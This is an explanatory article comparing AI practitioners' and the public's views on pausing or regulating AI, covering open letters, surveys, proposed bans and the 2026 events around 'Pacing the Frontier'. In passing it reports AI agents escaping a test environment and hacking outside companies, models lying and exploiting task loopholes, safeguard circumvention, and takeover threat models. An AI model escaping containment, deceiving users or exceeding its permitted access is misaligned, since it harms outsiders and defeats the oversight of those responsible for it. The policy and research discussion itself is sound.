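# Calls by AI and cybersecurity professionals to pause or regulate AI, and how their views compare with the public's

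## Practitioners, the public and how their views are measured

Since 2023, university researchers, staff and chief executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and cybersecurity professionals have publicly asked companies or governments to halt, slow or supervise AI. Others in the same professions have argued against slowing down. Pollsters have put many of the same questions to the general public, so the public's views can be compared with those of the professionals.

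Comparing practitioners' views with the public's requires some care because "pause" and "regulation" each cover several demands, and most evidence of these views comes from two different kinds of sources, signatures on open letters and answers to surveys.

### The groups

A practitioner is anyone whose work is to build, study or secure AI systems. This includes AI researchers, who publish or work on AI methods in universities, companies or public bodies. No register of AI researchers exists, so each survey team decides whom to count. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted anyone who had posted a paper in one of four AI-related categories on arXiv, an online repository of research papers, between January 2020 and February 2024. That definition includes social scientists who study AI and engineers who only apply it. In *How the U.S. Public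 and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on a pair of surveys from 2024, the US polling organisation Pew Research Center used the label "AI experts" for US residents who work on AI and had presented or published at any of 21 conferences. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning research conference, to the AI in Finance Summit New York, so speakers at trade events could qualify as well as academic scientists.

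Employees and executives of AI companies overlap with researchers, since many of them publish. They see their employers' unreleased models, and their salaries, shares and reputations depend on those models. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. But it is not always clear which position serves that stake. An employee who asks for a slowdown may be acting against self-interest, or may favour rules that would burden rivals more.

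Security professionals defend an organisation's computers, networks and data. They range from penetration testers, who attack a system with permission to find its flaws, to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the organisation's security. The *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, distinguishes AI security (protecting a system from theft and attack) from AI safety (making sure the system itself behaves well). A security professional may know a great deal about AI security without having any special knowledge of AI safety.

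National security practitioners are current and former military officers, intelligence officials and government advisers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists one of them, Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the signers of an appeal against superintelligence. The group's expertise is in weapons and rivalry between states, so it is more relevant to whether countries could enforce a slowdown than to what a model can do.

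The general public means the adult population of a country. Pew surveyed US residents for both groups it compared. O'Donovan and colleagues compared a worldwide sample of researchers with earlier polls of the UK public. They warn against taking that comparison too precisely, although they found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

### The technology in dispute

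A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. A developer can shut down an online service but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

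Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. It could speed up progress because each generation would help to build the next. AI already does part of this work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Research also involves choosing experiments and judging their results.

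### What each demand would stop

The most familiar demand is a development pause, a temporary halt to training more capable models. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that products already on the market and most AI research would continue, and suggested that "more powerful" could be defined by a limit on the computing power used in a training run.

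A prohibition bans a class of system until stated conditions hold, with no fixed end date. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Hardin reproduces, sets two: "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Pacing is looser and means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. Employees of AI companies used the word in the title of their 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for the means to control the pace, not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

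In a deployment pause, customers of AI companies stop putting existing AI tools into use until their defences catch up, while training of AI models can continue. Cobalt asked security staff about a "strategic pause", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Security Pros Want GenAI Deployment Pause* describes as a pause in deploying generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Restricted access means that a model exists but only some people may use it. The developer can restrict access by withholding the model from general release, or a government can impose the restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit hidden security flaws in widely used software. Axios reports that this pushed the US administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

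Licensing and inspection allow development to continue under supervision. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a US bill that would require every frontier developer to retain an outside auditor, licensed by a federal body, to judge whether its precautions were adequate. On Transformer's reading, though, the draft gave nobody the power to make a company follow the auditors' recommendations. Without that power, an inspection can produce information but cannot stop a company from going ahead.

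| Demand | What stops | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development pause | Training of models above a set level, for a limited time | AI companies by verifiable agreement; failing that, governments |
| Prohibition | All development of superintelligence until the conditions hold | Unspecified in the 2025 statement; in practice, national laws or a treaty |
| Pacing | Nothing at first; later, progress faster than an agreed rate | Governments and companies together, with tools that they have yet to build |
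| Deployment pause | New use of AI tools inside an organisation | The organisation's own management |
| Restricted access | Use of a particular model by anyone outside an approved group | The developer, or a government |
| Licensing or inspection | Work by a developer that lacks the required licence or audit | A regulator, or auditors whom it licenses |

Someone can consistently support one of these and oppose another. A CISO who wants six months to secure the company's chatbots may have no opinion about training runs. An AI company employee who wants pacing tools ready for an emergency may think a pause today would be a mistake. Counting both as people who "want a pause" would misrepresent their views.

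### What a signature proves

An open letter is good evidence that its signatories were willing to endorse the text, but it can't reliably show what their profession thinks because the organisers record only agreement.

The number of researchers who sign a letter shows only the minimum level of support in their field. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, but they may also have never seen the letter, or agreed with it but worried about their employer's reaction, disliked one sentence, or avoided signing anything. If 1,000 researchers sign, support could be anywhere from 50% to 100% in a field of 2,000, and anywhere from 1% to 100% in a field of 100,000. The minimum is therefore of little use unless the signers make up a large part of the field.

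Even the minimum level of support that signatures establish depends on how the field is defined. Pew searched conference programmes and found 8,377 potential experts in the United States, while O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 authors worldwide. A thousand signatures would be 12% of the first group and 0.6% of the second.

Signing the 2023 pause letter also did not mean agreeing with all of it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of an actual six-month pause when they signed. Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Only about a quarter of those approached took part, so the study cannot establish how common these motives were among signers.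 The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signers agreed with the letter completely and that people had maliciously added false names to an early version of the list.

In the copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that akrolsmir (2026) posted, 267 of 1,134 signers were anonymous, so outsiders had to rely on the organisers' own checks for nearly a quarter of the names.

### What a survey estimates

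A survey has one basic advantage over a letter, which is that people can answer no. The best surveys use random sampling: the pollster picks participants by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Chance alone will make such a sample differ a little from the population, and the margin of error expresses how large that difference is likely to be. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin, at 95% confidence, is

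1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, so a result of 50% would suggest a true figure between roughly 47% and 53%. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin. Population size hardly matters as long as the population is much larger than the sample, so 1,000 people chosen at random would give about the same precision for a field of 100,000 researchers as for all US adults.

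The margin covers only this one kind of error. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) lists three others: some people have no chance of being selected, some groups are less likely to reply, and some respondents misunderstand a question or misreport their opinion. Both Pew and *Polling Accuracy*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, put the real error at about twice the reported margin. An error of six points can make a poll show the wrong winner in a close election, but it matters much less when two groups differ by thirty points.

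The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who complete it. Self-selection bias arises when those who choose to answer a survey, or to sign a statement, differ from those who do not. A low response rate does not prove that a survey has this bias, but it makes a large bias possible. If a pollster invites 10,000 researchers, 1,000 reply and 600 of those favour a pause, the reported support is 60%. True support among those invited would be 6% if all 9,000 who did not reply were opposed, and 96% if they were all in favour. Neither extreme is plausible, but a 3-point margin of error does not reflect this uncertainty.

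Actual surveys of AI researchers have response rates of about this size. Pew emailed 7,933 people and received 1,013 responses, or about 13%. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of their responses. Pew's survey of the public had a 91% response rate among members of a standing panel who had already agreed to take surveys, but Pew puts the cumulative rate at 3% once people who declined to join the panel or later left it are counted.

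The public survey is still the more reliable of Pew's two, because pollsters know what the US population looks like. They can weight the answers, giving more influence to groups that replied too rarely, until the sample matches the country on characteristics such as age, race and education. No comparable benchmarks exist for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and states that they represent only the experts who replied. Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the expert survey, but the opinions of the 87% from whom it has no answers are a much larger source of uncertainty. OPRE (2024), a brief from a US government research office, notes that a low response rate can bring back a source of bias that random selection removes.

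Many cheaper polls recruit volunteers online instead of selecting people at random. Pew's analyses suggest that these opt-in polls may have errors twice as large, on average, as polls with random samples. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites AAPOR's view that a margin of error for such a sample is "misleading". He also cites a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues found evidence of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels and in 41% of cases in another.

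Differences in wording can lead two surveys to different results even when both reach the right people. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Their own questionnaire included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher could answer "5%" to the first question and "misinformation" to the second without contradiction, because the first measures whether people take a danger seriously and the second measures whether they rank it first.

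Who paid for a survey also matters. Cobalt, which sells security testing, commissioned a survey of 450 security staff and reported that 48% thought a strategic pause was needed, while 52% thought they could defend themselves without one. The two shares add up to 100%, so no one is shown as undecided, and even a random sample of 450 would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points, too wide to tell which side was larger. The Future of Life Institute released its own poll alongside the superintelligence statement, in which 5% of Americans supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If he subtracted the 5% from 100%, he counted everyone who was unsure as an opponent, which is the same mistake as assuming that everyone who did not sign a letter opposes it.

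## The call to halt development until it is shown to be safe

Supporters of a halt believe that nobody should build superintelligence until developers have shown that humans can control it. Most of the signatures behind this concern are on three public statements, two from 2023 and one from 2025, but only two of the three call for development to stop.

### The argument

The case for a halt rests on five premises, and different critics reject different ones.

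1. *Companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed soon.* Researchers who consider current methods a dead end reject this.
2. *Nobody understands AI systems well enough to control one far more capable than people.* Those who expect safety research to keep up, perhaps because AI will do much of it, reject this.
3. *The harm could be irreversible.* Those who expect society to adapt and build defences, as it has with other dangerous technologies, reject this.
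4. *The burden of proof lies with the builders.* Anyone who exposes the whole world to such a risk must first show that it is acceptably small. Some critics answer that nobody can show this without building the system.
5. *Governments can enforce a halt, and it is worth its cost.* Those who expect rivals to carry on, or who think the lost benefits too great, reject this.

Someone who accepts all five premises should conclude that development must stop until the builders have shown it is safe. Critics who put present harms first don't have to reject any of the premises, since their complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI companies already do.

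In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) explains that the workings of AI systems are opaque even to the engineers who make them, because they grow the systems from data instead of writing them line by line. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

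The most detailed defence of a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The paper cites easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still word a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. These failures are good evidence that control is imperfect now, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because methods of control may improve too. If developers carry the burden of proof, however, serious doubt about control is enough to justify a halt, even without proof that control will fail.

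Scher and colleagues doubt that AI itself could do the missing safety research. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would pose the danger that the research was meant to remove. They note that OpenAI once had a team that aimed to automate this research and that Anthropic still pursues that aim.

They concede that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted cyberattacks or even new biological weapons, but argue that a system that permanently took power from humans would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar point in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. He argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument and cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being switched off.

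Browne illustrates the burden of proof with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some scientists had worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. By contrast, Browne says, leading scientists report that they see no technical means of controlling superintelligence. The nuclear test shows that people can sometimes judge a catastrophic risk before taking it, but the physicists needed a theory to do so, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

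Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The paper argues that nuclear regulators already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But most respondents put the chance below 10%, and these estimates are opinions that no one can check against past cases, as engineers can with reactor parts.

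### Three statements, three demands

The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It listed dangers ranging from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to agree on safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute supported that phrase with a footnote citing an international principle that AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier standard to meet. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

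The first signers included Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The Decoder also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the drafting, and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Two days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers, but didn't say how many worked on AI. In August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of a halt, explained in TIME that he didn't sign because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

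The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, law or other specific action. The Center, a research non-profit, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to learn how many others shared them.

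The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Some security professionals also signed, including Bruce Schneier and Vijay Bolina, then Google DeepMind's CISO. TIME reported that nobody from Meta had signed at the launch. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The Center's list now includes a research scientist at Meta AI. The list has no running total, so the latest figure is from 30 May 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories.

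The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public consents. Its preamble cites economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security, and extinction. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, this time alongside politicians, religious leaders and actors. Harrison Dupré found that Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had not signed. Musk had signed the pause letter and by then ran an AI company.

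Counts of these signatures conflict. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 at the launch. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's main website showed 134,015, but in July the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Neither counter came with an explanation of the gap. Since anyone could sign, neither figure measures support among practitioners.

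### Why company leaders signed the extinction statement

Altman said he rejected the pause letter because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). The extinction statement was no more detailed, as Fortune noted, but it did not call for a pause, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models.

A second explanation is competition. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2023 that it believed the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure from rivals to continue. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which each company may prefer that all of them stop, but a company that stops alone loses its position without preventing the danger. The signatures are consistent with both this explanation and the less charitable suspicion that the leaders wanted favourable publicity.

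The 2025 statement asked governments to forbid, not merely delay, the declared aim of some of these companies. Altman has called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company", so signing would have meant calling for a ban on its main project. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which left the companies free to continue.

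### What followed the 2023 letter

The leading companies did not heed the letter, as Otto recalled when the 2025 statement appeared. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* says the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

The organisers had partly prepared for this in their 2023 replies to questions, where they admitted that good governance would take longer than six months and presented the pause as a way to build political will. They have since directed their demands at governments rather than companies. Aguirre wrote *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute after a summer in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. He concluded that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and asked every country to require a licence before development as well as before release,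 make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement.

The Center for AI Safety has moved in the same direction. Its one-sentence statement in 2023 did not ask for a slowdown, but in 2026 the center promised to give lawmakers the signatures on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

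Some people who share the organisers' fears think the pause letter did harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the other two texts, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he was wrong to welcome the letter. He says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as though all of them had wanted a pause in 2023. He does not measure this effect, and the letter did not stop the laboratory heads from signing a warning about extinction two months later.

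Other critics had correctly called the pause implausible from the start. It never happened, so whether six months would have made AI safer was never tested.

### When the prohibition would end

The 2025 statement doesn't specify who decides when its conditions are met. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean agreement among AI researchers, among the few who specialise in safety, or among scientists generally. Employees of AI companies know the systems best but have a stake in the outcome. The share of scientists who must agree is also unspecified. If nine researchers in ten were satisfied and Hinton and Bengio were not, people could reasonably disagree about whether a consensus existed.

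The statement requires agreement that development "will be done safely and controllably". The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose text appears in *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the prohibition but replaces "will be done" with "can be done". A safe method might satisfy the Declaration's wording, but the statement's wording also requires confidence that whoever builds the system will use that method.

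Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete tests. Researchers on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving such problems over several years. They would also have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and there would have to be strong controls on misuse. Someone could collect evidence for these tests before building the system, so they partly answer the complaint that safety is impossible to show in advance, though they can't remove all doubt. Mowshowitz thinks nobody will ever prove a superintelligence safe and that the realistic standard is an acceptably low risk, which leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

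Public buy-in is no better defined. It could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, in one country or in many. Aguirre said at the launch that the institute had asked humanity whether the race to superintelligence was acceptable, but its poll covered only the United States. The statement also has no rule for what happens if public support collapses after the ban has ended. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

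Russell reads the statement more modestly. He says in Hardin's press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and describes it as a proposal for "adequate safety measures" on a technology that, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On this reading, superintelligence would be treated like a new medicine, which a company may not sell until it has passed its trials. This fits the condition about scientific consensus well but not the condition about the public, because a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if people did not want it.

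How much ordinary AI work the ban would stop is just as uncertain. Mowshowitz argues that a sensible version would barely affect development in the next few years if sceptics are right that superintelligence is far away. Scher and colleagues describe a much stricter version. They would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so their limit would have prohibited training some existing models. They set it this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. People who sign the same statement could therefore expect anything from almost no change to an end to frontier training.

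### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

Advocates of a ban argue, against critics who call it unenforceable, that it could be enforced by monitoring hardware. Miotti notes that one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, and that data centres are visible by satellite. Scher and colleagues propose an inspection system in which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor every large cluster. An unmonitored site could hold at most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Violators would face sanctions first and then stronger measures.

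Monitoring chips would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a capability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ.

After a little more than four years, that would be 10²² operations, and their agreement requires no monitoring below that level. They therefore want to prohibit research that would make general AI more capable, though they admit that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think a ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

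A pause is harder to achieve politically than technically. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and propose building up to it in stages. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence domestically and then recruit other states. A British ban alone would cause little delay, because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

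Miotti replies that people were equally pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is encouraging evidence that rivals can cooperate, but a ban on superintelligence would have to work better than nuclear treaties, because its supporters believe a single successful violation could be fatal.

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that if nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it, a ban would require an official institution to build it. He worries that governments, which already command armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology in history. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

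Defending the statement against Ball's criticism, the writer Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they care about a goal and work out the policy later. Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, said that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. He has a point about the most detailed plan available, since Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their halt. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence.

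### What a halt would delay

One reply advocates give to the objection that a halt would postpone cures and prosperity is that most useful AI would remain. The 2023 letter promised a long "AI summer" of enjoying existing systems, and the 2025 campaign recommends specialised tools for medicine, energy and education. Scher and colleagues would exempt uses such as self-driving cars, but they admit that their agreement gives up some beneficial capabilities. It would have to, because a general model that could speed up medical research might also speed up AI research.

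The second reply is that society can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that postponing superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. The Future of Life Institute cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them, after which the field made rapid progress. This reply is strongest for a short pause. During a halt of several decades, many people would die of diseases that a more capable AI would have cured, and they could not benefit once development resumed. Whether such a halt is still worthwhile depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is, the number experts disagree about most.

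Scher and colleagues argue against continuing development for its benefits and stopping only when the danger is closer, because no one can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. If developers produce such a model before stopping, they argue, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as how companies train new ones, which would require far more intrusive surveillance.

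## The 2026 call from inside AI companies to prepare for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI progress in case the world later needs them. Unlike those calling for a halt, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Six weeks later, one of the signers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked for an immediate slowdown.

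### From June to October

Anthropic had already raised the idea on June 4, in a blog post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), saying it wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single "lab, company, or special interest group" should decide the pace. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic wanted a slowdown to be possible and OpenAI was discussing who should make such decisions.

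On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause model training. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to pause development at the top risk level, "critical", until it has better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

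*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, on July 28. The next day Altman told reporters in Washington that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios quoted the warning in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), days after OpenAI had released a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra.

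Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, and the news spread widely the next day. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI, then at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such a system.

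Amodei published his essay on September 12. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The evidence about Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is weaker and older. In a comment published with the July statement, the Google researcher Stephanie Chan listed him among leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. That position is closer to the July statement than to Amodei's request.

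OpenAI paused again on September 20, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company explained that a research model had gained limited internet access.

### What the signers asked for

The statement is only a few sentences long. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces it in full.

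In the opening sentence, the signers say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is "not guaranteed". Both an optimist and someone who expects human extinction could agree with that, so it doesn't show how large the signers think the risk is.

The signers warn only about AI that speeds up its own development, a more specific danger than those in the 2023 pause letter, which included propaganda and job losses. Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signers see "a real risk" that AI will then advance faster than people can understand or control.

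The signers say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" through a slowdown to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They say only that the option may be needed, and someone can want an option without expecting to use it.

The signers say companies do not slow down because every company and country faces competitive pressure, and because there is a lack of "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of all frontier AI development. They do not name any such tools, but technical ones might measure how much AI is accelerating research or verify what a data centre is being used for, and governance tools might be treaties, inspectorates and penalties.

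The request begins by mentioning existing work "to monitor frontier model releases". Nolan recounts that in the preceding two months the US administration had restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few published rules. Mowshowitz thinks the signers mentioned this work to present their request to the White House as an extension of its own policy. But monitoring releases would not be enough to control the pace of automated research, because a company can use a model internally long before selling it. Brandon Houghton, an OpenAI employee who signed, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders cannot examine.

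Finally, the signers ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The government could grant this whole request without anyone slowing down, because the signers set no deadline, no level of capability that would trigger a slowdown and no procedure for deciding on one.

Many headlines missed the difference between preparing for a slowdown and calling for one. CBS News, for example, ran *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. The Straits Times likewise described Anthropic's June post as a call to slow or suspend development, when the company had asked for the option to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

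### Who signed, and how far they agreed

The signers included Amodei and his fellow Anthropic founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, signed from OpenAI. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the one conspicuous absence. Dean Ball, who had criticised the proposed ban on superintelligence, was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures and signed in that role.

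Axios, Nolan and Mowshowitz do not name the statement's organisers. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. It was therefore partly a company position as well as a staff petition, and employees who signed it were not defying their management.

In the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day, 533 of the 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By August 4 the total had passed 1,300, according to Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress who endorsed the statement. By one early count, only about 4% of the staff at the three largest employers had signed, though the share was much higher among senior researchers.

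Seventy signers left public comments, which show that people with very different views signed the same call. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt at it could do more harm than good. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to move effort into safety research without reducing research overall.

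Many of them gave the same reason, that a crisis is a bad time to invent such a system. Even someone who doubts that pacing would work can accept this argument, because a panicked government may impose a slowdown anyway, and a badly designed one would be worse. The comments are not a random sample of the signers, so they can't be used to determine which view was most common.

### What Amodei asked for in September

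Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he arrived at either figure.

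His plan has three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

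| | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Amodei's essay, September |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress now? | No | Yes, without halting training |
| Who should act | The US government, with other countries | AI companies first, then governments |
| Main danger | Automated research that outruns human control | The same, and misaligned agents that attack outsiders |
| First step | International work on tools for pacing | Outside evaluators inside each company |
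| What the authors promise to do | Nothing | Admit evaluators to Anthropic |

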